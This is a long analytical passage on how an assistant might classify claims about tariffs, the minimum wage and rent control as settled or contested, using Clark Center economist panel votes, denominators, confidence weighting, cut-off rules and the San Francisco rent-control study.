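Since September 2022, the Clark Center's *Methodology* has defined a "substantial" effect as one large enough to matter and a "measurable" effect as one whose direction, at least, is clear. The choice of word can reverse a survey result even if the economists' views are the same. For example, 10 of 45 economists might expect a tariff to raise employment in an industry a lot, while 30 expect a small increase and five expect no change. If the centre asks about a measurable increase, 40 agree. If it asks about a substantial one, 10 agree and up to 35 disagree. An assistant that saw only the second vote might tell a user that economists reject the idea that the tariff creates jobs, even though 40 of the 45 expect it to.

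In the real poll of winter 2024–25, the panel divided on a "substantial" boost to cleantech jobs but largely agreed on "measurably" slower growth. The two statements are about different effects, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but the panelists' comments show that it mattered. Daron Acemoglu of MIT thought tariffs might help if the government also strongly supported clean technology, but that even then the effect might not be "substantial". James Stock of Harvard judged the word by the standards of an industry that employs few people for its size. A user who reads "substantial" probably has neither standard in mind.

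If the panel agrees that an effect is substantial, the assistant can also treat the weaker claim, that the effect exists, as having the panel's support. If the panel rejects "substantial", the vote doesn't show whether a smaller effect exists. Agreement that an effect is "measurable" doesn't justify telling a user that it is large. Neither "substantial" nor "measurable" corresponds to a number, so these votes can't settle whether a tariff will raise prices by 10%.

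Votes from before 2022 need more care, because the centre's polls had no published definition of "substantially" and also used words such as "significant" and "negligible". In 2018 Robert Hall of Stanford agreed that supply chains had made tariffs substantially more costly, then commented, "Probably not a big deal, at least yet." His vote and comment would be hard to reconcile under the present definition. Words for shares are also imprecise. In 2024 the Clark Center asked whether consumers in a country that imposes tariffs bear "a substantial portion" of them through higher prices. An economist who thinks consumers bear 40% could agree with that statement but reject the 2019 wording, "primarily".

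### Compound and conditional statements

Some statements contain several claims but allow only one vote. The 2019 statement on poorer households covered both prices and employment. Shimer agreed with it, at a confidence of 3, but explained that he strongly agreed about prices and expected the effect on employment to fall on the middle of the income distribution. His vote therefore counts in favour of a claim about jobs that he didn't accept. Agreement with "A and B" should mean agreement with each part, but Shimer's vote shows that it doesn't always, and disagreement could be aimed at either part. The assistant should therefore read the comments before it applies a vote on the whole statement to one part.

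Statements that bundle several policies are even worse matches. The 2025 statement covered sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs together, so an economist who liked export controls on semiconductors but disliked steel tariffs had only one vote to cover both. A more recent Clark Center statement, about populism, combines policies on "trade, investment and/or migration". Even lopsided votes on such statements can't be used to classify a claim about tariffs alone.

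A survey statement can also include a reason for its claim. The 2012 statement on China said that trade makes most Americans better off because, among other advantages, they can buy cheaper goods. CEPR (2015), a think tank in Washington, objected that the wording left it unclear what the economists were voting on, and that a simple statement about the net benefit to most Americans would have avoided the problem. It also complained that a reporter had used the poll to write that almost any mainstream economist would say most Americans had benefited. The objection is fair, because the vote doesn't show how many economists would accept the plainer statement, though the number may be just as high.

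The assistant has to keep the condition when it reports a vote on a conditional statement. The European panel, for example, voted on retaliation "in the event that" a threat fails to deter a tariff. An "uncertain" vote on such a statement can reflect doubt about whether the condition will occur or about what would follow. Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth responded to the statement on global growth by asking what he was supposed to assume. He thought major trade wars would be bad, but didn't know whether they would happen. Another panelist could be sure that a trade war was coming but unsure what it would do, and both could reasonably choose "uncertain." If the condition has since come true, some of the doubt is gone, and the old vote probably understates how much the panel would agree today.

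### When no statement matches

Most user claims about tariffs don't exactly match a survey statement, so the assistant must either infer an answer from the vote on a related statement or leave the claim unclassified.

There is a good case for inferring economists' views on products the survey didn't cover. The centre can't poll its members about every product, and economists don't reason about each one from scratch. Oliver Hart of Harvard explained his vote on steel and aluminium by saying that free trade raises national income and that exceptions are "rare and hard to spot". If that is why the panel voted as it did, the same economists would very likely reject a similar claim about copper. An assistant that refused to draw this conclusion would move back towards false balance by treating a well-understood question as if economists had nothing to say about it.

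The trouble is that each inference depends on the economics of whoever makes it, which is what the survey was supposed to replace. The risks also add up. Suppose a claim differs from the nearest statement in three ways, and each difference has a 90% chance of leaving the panel's view unchanged. If the chances are independent, the match holds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73,

so more than a quarter of such matches would fail, even before anyone asks whether the panel was right.

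A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant infer a claim from a survey statement when the claim follows logically from it, as "measurable" follows from "substantial". The assistant can also infer when only the product, country or year differs and the panelists' stated reasons clearly apply to the new case, but it should then say that it is extending a vote on something else. It shouldn't infer from one outcome to another. A vote on welfare can't settle a claim about jobs, because a policy can create jobs in one industry and still leave the country worse off. The assistant therefore shouldn't use the steel vote for the claim about factory jobs, or any of these votes for the claim about security.

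Two other sources are of limited help in filling the gap. *What Do Economists Think About Tariffs?* (Heil, Höslinger and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the tariff rates economists expect and recommend. The recommended rates depend partly on each economist's aims, which is also a weakness of NABE's questions about support for a policy. The Clark Center reported an "overall consensus" at its October 2025 conference that US tariff policy will damage the economy, but outsiders can't check this because most sessions were off the record and the centre published no statement or vote for the conclusion.

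If neither kind of inference works, the assistant should treat the claim as unclassified rather than "contested", which means that a survey found economists divided. If the assistant tells a user that "economists disagree about whether tariffs win concessions", it is reporting a division it has not observed. It would be more accurate to say that it knows of no survey on the question, and then describe the research and how strong it is.

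## Measuring agreement and setting a cut-off: the minimum wage

Once an assistant has found a survey statement that matches a user's claim, it has to decide whether the votes amount to agreement. This is difficult because people can count the same votes differently. In 2021 the Clark Center's US panel voted on whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment, and commentators have since put agreement in that vote at 45%, 50% and 76%.

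### Choosing the denominator

Much of the gap comes from the denominator, the group that makes up the 100%. Imagine a panel of 40 economists. Six strongly agree with a statement, 14 agree, eight are uncertain, four disagree, two have no opinion and six don't answer. Twenty people accept the statement, and that number gives four different percentages:

- 50% of the whole panel (20 of 40)
- 59% of those who answered (20 of 34)
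- 62.5% of those who answered, leaving out "no opinion" (20 of 32)
- 83% of those who voted for or against (20 of 24)

All four are correct. If the denominator is the whole panel, an economist who didn't answer lowers the agreement as much as one who disagreed. Counting only the votes for and against leaves out the eight economists who were uncertain, and a user would want to know about them.

The Clark Center uses two denominators on the same page. Its unweighted charts give percentages of all members of a panel, including those who did not answer, while its confidence-weighted charts leave those people out.

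Missing answers alone can determine how a claim is classified. When the Clark Center put the 2021 statements to its European panel, 10 of the 48 members did not answer. Even if the other 38 had all agreed, the unweighted chart would have shown only 79% agreement. A developer with a cut-off of 80% of the panel would therefore have had to call the claim contested, whatever those 38 economists thought.

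The best denominator for classifying claims is probably everyone who agreed, disagreed or was uncertain, which is 32 people in the invented panel. "No opinion" is the answer for panelists who feel unqualified, so excluding it loses little information. But some economists may skip a statement because they don't want their vote on it to be public. An assistant should therefore check that most of the panel answered, and say so if many did not.

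### Weighting votes by confidence

In a weighted chart, each vote counts in proportion to the panelist's confidence score. The share that agrees is

(total confidence of those who agree) / (total confidence of everyone who reports one).

Suppose that in the invented panel the average confidence is 7 among those who agree, 4 among the uncertain and 6 among those who disagree, and that the two people with no opinion report none. Agreement is then

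(20 × 7) / (20 × 7 + 8 × 4 + 4 × 6) = 140 / 196 ≈ 71%.

The centre's two charts would show 50% and 71%. Dropping eight people from the denominator accounts for 12.5 of the 21 points between them, and confidence accounts for only about nine, though a reader would naturally attribute the whole difference to confidence.

There is a reasonable case for weighting answers by confidence, because Gordon and Dahl found that specialists report somewhat more confidence than their colleagues. Weighting therefore gives specialists a little more influence without requiring anyone to decide who counts as one. But panelists choose their own scores, and two equally knowledgeable economists may report a 5 and a 9. The scores also measure certainty rather than accuracy.

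Weighting can also make a panel look more decided than it is. In a 2013 vote on whether a $9 minimum wage would be a desirable policy, 35% of the economists who gave an opinion were uncertain, but the Clark Center's weighted chart shows 23%. The one panelist who strongly disagreed accounted for 3% of those with an opinion and 6% of the weighted chart.

So it makes sense to classify a claim by its unweighted votes and use the weighted votes as a check. If the two put the claim in different classes, it is close to the cut-off, and the assistant should be wary of stating it without qualification.

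### Agreement, camps and shared uncertainty

Suppose a news story reports only that 10 of 40 economists accepted a claim. If the other 30 rejected it, the panel largely agrees that the claim is false. If the other 30 were uncertain, most of the panel thinks the evidence is too weak or too mixed to tell. If 12 rejected it and 18 didn't answer, those who answered are split into two camps of similar size. In the first case, a good answer from the assistant could say that the claim is false. In the second, it could explain what the evidence can't yet show, and in the third, it could set out each camp's reasons.

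Statisticians have measures of dispersion, meaning how widely the votes spread over the answer scale. The most familiar is the standard deviation. Number the answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", leave out "no opinion", and calculate

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n ),

where xᵢ is each economist's answer, x̄ is the average answer and n is the number of economists. In the invented panel the average is 3.69 and s is 0.92. The lowest possible value is 0, when everyone gives the same answer, and the highest is 2, when half the panel strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees.

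The numbering puts "uncertain" halfway between "agree" and "disagree", but an economist who is sure that nobody knows doesn't really hold a position between the two. The standard deviation, s, can also be the same for very different panels. It is 1 if 20 economists agree and 20 disagree, and also if 30 are uncertain, five strongly agree and five strongly disagree.

Relative entropy avoids the numbering and uses only the share of votes in each category:

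H = −( Σ pₖ ln pₖ ) / ln 5,

where pₖ is the share that chose answer k, and a category with no votes adds nothing. It runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when the votes spread evenly over all five. The invented panel scores 0.80. But leaving out the numbers also leaves out the order of the answers. A panel that splits evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" scores 0.43, and so does one that splits evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

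Both measures are zero whether all 40 economists agree or all 40 are uncertain. This matters less in forecasting, a common use of such measures, because the amount of agreement can itself be a useful signal. *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales* (2018) expresses agreement on an answer scale as a percentage, and reports that the degree of agreement among consumers helps to predict unemployment in most of the countries it covers. An assistant needs to know which answer people agreed on, so it is better off with counts of how many agreed, disagreed and were uncertain.

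### The votes on the minimum wage

The Clark Center's US panel voted on the minimum wage in 2013, 2015 and 2021. The exact wording matters because the size of the increase and the description of its effect changed from poll to poll.

In February 2013 the Clark Center asked whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour "would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment". The poll's second statement was that the "distortionary costs" of a $9 minimum, indexed to inflation, were "sufficiently small compared with the benefits to low-skilled workers who can find employment" for this to be "a desirable policy".

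In September 2015 the Clark Center asked its panel whether they agreed that, if the minimum wage is raised gradually to $15 by 2020, "the employment rate for low-wage US workers will be substantially lower" than under the status quo. In February 2021, when the federal minimum was $7.25, it asked whether a $15 minimum "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states". The panel also voted on whether tying the federal minimum to state or local conditions, such as living costs, would be better than keeping the existing system.

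The table shows the number of panelists behind each result, calculated from the published percentages and the size of the panel. The 2015 and 2021 percentages are poll figures quoted in *Biden and Krugman Are Misleading the Public about Minimum Wage* (Harsanyi, 2021).

| Statement, shortened | Date | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No opinion | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment | 2013 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
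| $9, indexed to inflation, would be a desirable policy | 2013 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| $15 by 2020 will make low-wage employment substantially lower | 2015 | 11 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| $15 would lower low-wage employment in many states | 2021 | 19 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Pegging the federal minimum to local conditions would be preferable | 2021 | 18 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The 2013 panel had two camps of almost equal size on jobs. Michael Greenstone of Chicago wrote that the evidence "now pretty decisively shows no employment effect". Caroline Hoxby of Stanford saw high unemployment among low-skilled workers as a sign that their wages were already too high for everyone who wanted a job to find one. Part of the division was over the word "noticeably". David Cutler of Harvard expected work to be a bit harder to find but wrote that the word had made him pause, and Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought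 there would surely be some effect but that the word was a reach.

The same economists agreed with the "desirable policy" statement by 18 to four. Only 12 panelists had rejected the claim about jobs, so at least six of the 18 must have supported the policy without ruling out that it would make work noticeably harder to find. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small loss of jobs, but thought higher wages would still raise the average earnings of low-skilled workers. Robert Hall of Stanford objected that the gains would go to somewhat more skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled. Others compared the policy with alternatives, and Pete Klenow of Stanford preferred the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings through the tax system.

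Arindrajit Dube, a leading minimum-wage researcher, drew a similar distinction in testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, saying that more economists supported an increase than opposed it even though scholars disagreed about its precise impact. An assistant therefore can't use the vote of 18 to four as evidence that economists expect no job losses, or the vote of 13 to 12 as evidence that they are evenly split on whether to raise the minimum wage.

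The dispersion measures do badly on these two votes. The standard deviation is 0.86 for the statement on jobs and 0.85 for the one on desirability, so it hardly distinguishes the even split on jobs from the clear lean on desirability. Relative entropy puts them in the wrong order, with 0.68 for jobs and 0.75 for desirability, because three panelists chose a "strongly" answer on desirability and none did on jobs. Merging the five answers into three helps. *Measuring and assessing economic uncertainty* (2020) uses a geometric measure that reaches its maximum when the answers divide equally among three categories, as they nearly did in the 2013 vote on jobs. Relative entropy calculated on three categories, dividing by ln 3, is 0.99 for jobs and 0.87 for desirability.

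Even this version doesn't distinguish the 2013 vote on jobs from the 2015 one, which scores 0.98. The percentage of votes for and against doesn't either, since it is 52% in both years. In 2015, however, the uncertain economists were the largest group, and several explained why. Larry Samuelson of Yale wrote that existing estimates of how employers respond to wages are only "local", meaning that they come from small changes and reveal little about such a large one. Eric Maskin of Harvard wasn't sure that previous studies were much of a guide, for the same reason. Both were describing a gap in the evidence that more debate would not fill.

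The panel was more certain about another statement in the 2015 poll, that a $15 minimum wage would substantially increase total US output. Only one panelist agreed, and a majority rejected the claim, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*.

### How commentators have counted these votes

People on both sides have quoted the 2015 vote in ways that hide how many panelists were uncertain. According to Harsanyi, the columnist Paul Krugman linked to the poll when he wrote that only a minority of economists thought a $15 minimum would have large employment costs. That is true, since 11 of the 42 panelists thought so, but even fewer, 10, rejected the claim. Cafe Hayek (2015), an economics blog that opposes minimum wages, criticised the 74% who, it wrote, had disagreed, been uncertain or expressed no opinion. That figure includes five panelists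 who didn't answer, and nobody who did answer chose "no opinion".

The Washington Examiner's *Opposition to a $15 minimum wage is not at all ‘radical’* gives a more careful count. In it, Anthony O'Brien, an economist at Lehigh University, reports that 30% agreed, 43% were uncertain and 27% disagreed, and specifies that these are shares of the economists who responded.

Berkeley economist Michael Reich cited the Booth surveys as evidence that most economists think minimum wages have only small negative effects on employment. Cafe Hayek (2017) replied that only a minority of the panel had agreed with this, and that fewer than 50 economists from seven universities can't speak for the profession. The blog is right that there was no such majority, since 12 panelists rejected "noticeably harder" in 2013 and 10 rejected "substantially lower" in 2015. But the panel hadn't voted on whether the effects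 are small, and some of the uncertain economists may well have thought they were. William Nordhaus of Yale, for example, wrote in 2015 that the evidence pointed to a fall in employment of perhaps 1–2%.

The 2021 vote on jobs produced the widest range of figures. Harsanyi reported that 45% of the whole panel agreed, which is slightly higher than 19 of 43, presumably because he added two rounded percentages. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave 50%. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, arrived at 76% by counting only the votes for and against. FEE complained in *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021) that a journalist had cited the 45% without adding that just 14% disagreed. The complaint is fair, but a reader who sees only the 76% won't learn that a third of the panel was uncertain.

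Different wording is a simpler explanation than a change of mind for the rise in agreement from 26% in 2015 to 45% in 2021. The 2015 statement was about a substantial fall in employment, while the 2021 statement was about any fall at all, in many states. Judith Chevalier of Yale pointed this out in her comment and added that no existing study rules out some effect on employment. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT asked whether a doubling of wages with a 1% fall in employment would count as a yes or a no.

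Comparisons over longer periods have the same problem. Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage* compares the 26% with a poll from the late 1940s in which 90% of economists agreed that raising the minimum wage increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers. The older claim didn't include the word "substantially", so the two figures can't show how far opinion moved. Opinion probably did shift a long way, and later research gave economists reasons to change their minds.

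None of the eight newest polls on the Clark Center's US page is about the minimum wage. An assistant that relies on the 2021 vote should give its date, since the vote is more than five years old and $15 buys less now than it did then.

### Testing three cut-offs

A cut-off is the level of agreement above which a claim counts as settled. Here are three that a developer might plausibly choose:

- Majority rule: more than half of those who answered agree.
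- For-or-against rule: at least 75% of the votes for or against are in favour.
- Strict rule: at least 75% of those who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain are in favour, and no more than 10% are against.

Each rule also works in reverse, to settle a claim as false. The panel unanimously rejected the claim that steel and aluminium tariffs would improve Americans' welfare, so all three rules settle that claim as false. The next table applies the rules to the minimum-wage votes and to the 2019 vote on who bears the cost of tariffs.

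| Statement, shortened | Majority rule | For-or-against rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest tariffs fall primarily on American households, 2019 | 80%: settled | 100%: settled | 84% for, 0% against: settled |
| $9 makes it noticeably harder to find employment, 2013 | 37%: contested | 52%: contested | 38% for, 35% against: contested |
| $9 is a desirable policy, 2013 | 51%: settled | 82%: settled | 53% for, 12% against: contested |
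| $15 makes employment substantially lower, 2015 | 30%: contested | 52%: contested | 30% for, 27% against: contested |
| $15 lowers employment in many states, 2021 | 48%: contested | 76%: settled | 49% for, 15% against: contested |
| Pegging to local conditions is preferable, 2021 | 45%: contested | 82%: settled | 45% for, 10% against: contested |

Three of the six classifications depend on which rule is used, and some also depend on a single economist's vote. The 2021 claim about jobs passes the for-or-against rule with 19 votes to six, but one more vote against would have lowered it to 73%, below the cut-off. The "desirable policy" statement passes the majority rule with 18 of 35 votes, and would fail if one supporter had been uncertain. By contrast, the tariff claim would fail the strict rule only if four economists had moved from "agree" to "uncertain". Counting how many people would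 have to change their votes is a quick way to judge how far to trust a classification.

The for-or-against rule is the hardest to defend because it ignores economists who are uncertain. As many economists were uncertain about pegging the minimum wage to local conditions as were in favour, yet the rule still gives 82% agreement. In an extreme case, a claim would count as settled if three economists agreed, one disagreed and 36 were uncertain.

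The choice between a lenient rule and a strict one depends on how harmful each rule's errors would be. Under the for-or-against rule, the assistant would tell a low-paid worker as fact that a $15 federal minimum would reduce employment in many states. Fewer than half of the economists who gave an opinion had accepted this, and several panelists stressed in their comments that the losses might be small. Under the strict rule, the assistant would call the claim contested. A café owner in a low-wage state who heard only that "economists disagree" would not learn that three times as many panelists accepted the claim as rejected it.

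The break-even formula from the first section isn't enough to set the cut-off, because it uses the probability that a claim is true rather than the share of economists who accept it. To estimate that probability from the share, a developer would need to know how often claims with similar support have turned out to be true.

Without such a record, the strict rule is safer, as long as the assistant reports the vote when it calls a claim contested. Even if that label is too cautious, the vote gives the café owner most of what she needs, whereas a user who hears an unqualified statement has no sign that anything is missing. The developer should also set the rule, including the denominator, before looking at the votes, because someone who already knows the 2021 result can make the claim about jobs settled or contested by choosing whom to count.

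It seems better to keep one cut-off and add more detail to the answer when more depends on it than to vary the cut-off with the stakes. If a firm planning an investment got a stricter standard than a student doing homework, the same claim would be settled in one conversation and contested in the next, the kind of inconsistency a fixed classification is meant to prevent.

### Two labels or four

With only two labels, a change in one vote can greatly change the assistant's answer. In the winter of 2024–25, 33 panelists agreed that disruption from tariffs and trade wars would measurably slow global growth, nine were uncertain and one disagreed. That is 77% in favour, so the claim is settled under the strict rule. If one supporter had been uncertain instead, the figure would have been 74% and the claim would have been labelled contested. The assistant might then have described economists as disagreeing,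 although only one of the 43 panelists disagreed with the claim.

A graded scale could keep "settled" as the strict rule defines it and divide contested claims into three kinds:

- Leaning: one side has at least twice as many votes as the other, and at least as many as the uncertain group.
- Unsure: the uncertain group is the largest.
- Divided: any other result.

With one vote fewer, the claim about global growth would move from settled to leaning, and the assistant would still report that most of the panel accepted it. The 2021 claim about jobs is labelled leaning, the 2015 claim unsure, and the 2013 claim divided. Neither the two-way label nor the dispersion measures showed the difference between the 2015 and 2013 claims. The labels also suit OpenAI's rule that attention should be proportional to acceptance. Anthropic's test is whether a consensus exists, so it needs only the line between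 settled and everything else.

The drawback is that more labels mean more boundaries, and somebody has to defend each one. For example, 18 panelists rejected the claim that higher solar tariffs would substantially boost cleantech jobs, 17 were uncertain and eight agreed. The claim is therefore labelled "leaning towards false", but if one opposed economist had been uncertain instead, it would be "unsure". An outsider can check a single cut-off in a few seconds, while four labels take longer to explain and audit. Still, a mistake between neighbouring labels does less damage than one between "settled" and "contested", because the assistant reports the same three counts whichever label it uses.

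Neither system distinguishes claims about a policy's effects from claims about whether the policy is desirable. The 2021 statement about jobs and the 2013 statement about a desirable policy are both classed as leaning. More evidence could in principle move the first to settled, but two economists who agreed about every effect of a $9 minimum could still disagree about whether it was desirable. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago wrote of the 2013 statement that the answer "depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning how much weight one gives to those who gain and those who lose.

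## Separating effects from values: rent control

A user who tells an assistant that "rent control is bad policy" is making several claims about the policy's effects. Rent control may reduce the number of apartments for rent, lower their quality, raise rents in buildings it doesn't cover, and let tenants stay in their homes longer. The user is also making a value judgement about how much current tenants should count compared with people who will look for an apartment later.

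Suppose everyone accepts that a city's rent control saves its present tenants $100 million a year and costs later renters $120 million. If we ignore the effects on landlords, someone who counts every dollar equally will oppose the policy. Someone who gives present tenants' dollars 1.5 times the weight, because the savings keep families in their neighbourhoods, will support it, since 1.5 × 100 is more than 120. Economists can estimate the two dollar amounts, but they can't determine by studying rents whether the right weight is above or below 1.2, the point at which the gains and losses balance.

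### The votes on rent control

In its 2012 *Rent Control* poll, the Clark Center asked its US panel whether they agreed that "local ordinances that limit rent increases for some rental housing units", such as those in New York and San Francisco, had had "a positive impact" over three decades on the amount and quality of "broadly affordable rental housing" in the cities that used them. *Evidence on Rent Control*, from the conservative think tank American Experiment, reports that 81% disagreed and 2% agreed, which on a panel of 41 is 33 economists against one. Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth seemed to think the answer was obvious, suggesting that the centre might next ask whether the sun goes around the earth. PolicyEd, an educational website, puts disagreement at 95%, probably because it used the confidence-weighted chart.

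In July 2024 the Clark Center polled its panel on President Biden's proposal to cap annual rent increases at 5%. Its *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* describes the cap as applying to landlords with more than 50 units, who would have lost federal tax breaks if they exceeded it. One statement in the poll was that the cap "would substantially reduce the amount of available apartments for rent" over ten years. According to NMHC, a trade group for apartment landlords, 62% agreed and 7% disagreed, or 28 economists against three.

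The other two statements were that the cap "would make middle-income Americans substantially better off" and that it "would substantially reduce US income inequality". One panelist agreed with the first, and nobody agreed with the second. Weighted by confidence, 74% disagreed with the first and 79% with the second. The centre's weighted figures for the first add up to 92%, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong.

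In a later Clark Center poll, *Housing in New York*, panelists voted on whether freezing the rents of all the city's rent-stabilized apartments for four years "would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing for low- and middle ...", and whether it "would be a substantial deterrent to private housing investment in the city". A third statement was about loosening restrictions on construction instead. *At Vox, a Conversation on Rent Control* (2026), an interview with the economist J.W. Mason, reports that the city's Rent Guidelines Board approved a two-year freeze in June 2026, so the four-year freeze in the poll doesn't exactly match the policy.

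The table applies the strict rule from the previous section and counts everyone in the fourth column as uncertain.

| Statement, shortened | Poll | Agree | Uncertain or no opinion | Disagree | No answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on rent increases have had a positive impact on the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing | 2012 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 3 | Settled as false |
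| A 5% cap would substantially reduce the apartments available for rent | 2024 | 28 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Leaning towards true |
| A four-year freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing | New York | 3 | 6 | 32 | 4 | Settled as false |
| A four-year freeze would substantially deter private housing investment | New York | 33 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Settled |
| Looser construction rules, with no freeze, would substantially boost private housing investment | New York | 39 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Settled |

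The 2024 vote on supply is weaker than the others partly because several panelists doubted that the 5% cap would bind, or keep rents below what landlords would otherwise charge. Judith Chevalier of Yale agreed with the direction of the effect but thought 5% might be too high to matter. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected supply to fall wherever the cap did bind. Support for the claim that a binding cap reduces rental supply is therefore probably stronger than the 28-to-three vote suggests.

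Commentators have used these votes as judgments on whether rent control is good policy, though none of the statements addressed that question. Citing the 2012 poll, Fortune (2025) wrote that economists "universally" hate rent control. American Experiment cited the same vote after stating that economists generally agree rent control is "a bad idea". The Cato Institute's *Economists Reject Biden-Harris Rent Control Plan* (2024) treated three votes on effects as a rejection of the plan. Even the Clark Center called the 5% cap "counterproductive". The panel had rejected the claim that the cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off, but this doesn't show that they expected it to do harm, since an economist who expected it to have no effect would also have rejected the claim.

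### What "positive impact" and "broadly affordable" ask of a voter

Panelists in 2012 had to judge the amount and quality of housing together as one "positive impact". If a city ends up with fewer but better apartments, the answer depends on how much weight a panelist gives to each. As with the steel and aluminium vote, disagreeing could mean either that the policy did harm or that it had no effect, but the comments suggest that most panelists meant that it did harm.

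"Broadly affordable" is harder to interpret. A controlled apartment is affordable for the tenant who has it, but not for someone who can't get one. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford wrote that such apartments don't end up with people on low incomes. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale accepted that price controls discourage new supply, but added that without rent control nobody outside the top 1% would be left in Manhattan. Her second point counts in favour of rent control if "affordable" means that people of ordinary means still live in the city, but her first counts against it if the word means that a newcomer can find a cheap apartment.

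In the New York poll, three economists made similar forecasts but voted differently. Chevalier, Aaron Edlin of Berkeley and Robert Shimer of Chicago all thought a freeze would or might help sitting tenants, and none expected it to help people looking for an apartment. Edlin voted "uncertain", Chevalier "disagree" and Shimer "strongly disagree". Chevalier put "availability" in quotation marks in her comment, which suggests that she disagreed because of that word. Edlin seems to have weighed one group's gains against the other's losses and found no clear answer.

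None of these statements covers whether tenants get to stay in their homes, which is often the main reason people support rent control. The Urban Institute's *Rent Control* (2019) says that economic analyses often ignore the benefits of stable neighbourhoods and preventing displacement. An economist could think rent control is very good at keeping people in their homes and still vote with the majority in every row of the table.

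### A policy with two effects: San Francisco

*The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) measured both effects in San Francisco. The city introduced rent control in 1979 but exempted owner-occupied buildings with four or fewer apartments. In November 1994 voters narrowly removed the exemption. Small buildings built in 1979 or earlier came under rent control, while similar buildings built in 1980 or later remained exempt. Tenants had chosen their apartments before the vote, so the building's age determined almost at random which of them gained rent control.

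The researchers compared 44,502 tenants in small buildings from 1900–1979 with 1,861 in small buildings from 1980–1990, and used address records to follow them wherever they moved in the United States. They estimated

Y(i, t) = α(i) + δ(z, t) + γ(s, t) + β(t) × T(i) + ε(i, t),

where Y is 1 if tenant i still lives at the old address in year t and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if the law covered the tenant's building. The term α allows for lasting differences between tenants. The terms δ and γ restrict the comparison to people in the same zip code z who had moved in during the same year s, and ε is everything the model leaves unexplained. The effect of rent control in year t is then β(t). The two groups showed no diverging trends before the law changed, which supports the comparison.

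Rent control helped covered tenants stay in their homes. In 2000–2004, 18.3% of the comparison group still lived at their old address, and the share among covered tenants was 3.5 percentage points higher, an increase of about 19%. Covered tenants were also 4.5 points more likely to live anywhere in San Francisco. In neighbourhoods where house prices rose fastest, covered tenants aged 40 to 65 who had lived in their apartment for at least four years were 6.2 points more likely to stay, but those of the same age who had arrived more recently were 10.7 points less likely to stay. Diamond and colleagues suspect that landlords evicted these newer tenants or paid them to leave.

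Landlords also took apartments off the rental market. Owners of covered buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to convert them to condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership. In the long run the number of renters in covered buildings fell by about 15%, and the number in apartments still under rent control fell by about 25%. The estimate for conversions is precise. The estimate for renters in covered buildings is imprecise, at 14.5% with a standard error of 7.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 29%.

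The 15% is the fall in rental supply in the buildings covered by San Francisco's 1994 expansion of rent control, when the limit on increases was 60% of inflation. People often misquote it. American Experiment, for example, describes it as a fall in the city's total rental supply after the city capped increases at 7% a year, a cap that dates from 1979. Small multi-family buildings made up about 44% of the city's rental housing in 1990, so the direct citywide loss was at most about 0.44 × 15%, or 7%. In a 2018 working-paper version, Diamond and colleagues estimated that the lost supply raised rents across the city by 5.1%. In the 2019 version, they say only that it "likely" raised them.

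Mason argues that the study is really about a badly designed law, because San Francisco let landlords escape rent control through conversion. He says New York's 2019 reforms show that a city can forbid this. He also doubts that a freeze deters construction in New York, where most new buildings are exempt, although the panel voted 33 to two that it would. These disagreements are about effects, and evidence from cities with different rules could narrow them. An assistant that cites the San Francisco result should mention that the law allowed conversions.

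The study also shows why it matters whether a survey statement refers to housing or to rental housing. An older statement from the AEA membership surveys is that a ceiling on rents reduces the quantity and quality of housing available. It is clearer than the 2012 wording in that it gives the direction of the effect and leaves out affordability. But an apartment converted for owner-occupation still counts as housing. In San Francisco the number of owner-occupiers in covered buildings rose by about 8%, and the fall in the total population of those buildings was too small to distinguish from zero. The result therefore supports a claim about rental housing much better than one about housing in general. It doesn't support the claim about quality, because owners renovated and rebuilt to attract richer residents. The AEA's "ceiling on rents" also sounds like a fixed maximum, whereas San Francisco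 limits rent increases and lets landlords reset the rent between tenants.

Diamond and colleagues describe the 1994 law as a transfer from the city's future renters to the people renting there at the time. If every economist accepted this description, the effect on supply would be settled, but people could still disagree about whether to adopt the policy. Some will think it unfair that newcomers pay for the security of people who happened to arrive first, while others will think that people with jobs, schools and friends in a neighbourhood have a stronger claim to live there. The researchers also suggest that government subsidies or tax credits could protect tenants with less harm to supply. This is a reason to prefer those policies where they are available, but a voter may only be able to choose between rent control and no new protection.

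### A sorting test for survey statements

Before counting votes, whoever classifies a claim can ask three questions about the survey statement:

1. Does it contain a word of approval or disapproval? Examples are "desirable", "fair", "good idea" and "benefits exceed costs".
2. Which outcome does it name, and for whom? If it combines several outcomes or groups, voters have to decide how much each one counts.
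3. What is the implied comparison? A policy can be better than doing nothing and worse than an alternative.

One test for doubtful cases is to imagine two economists who agree on every number. If they could still vote differently, the statement either contains a value judgement or is vague. A definition fixes vagueness. Once both economists accept that "substantial" means at least 5%, they must vote the same way on whether a fall in supply is substantial. But a definition of "desirable" would make them agree only if it settled whose interests count for more.

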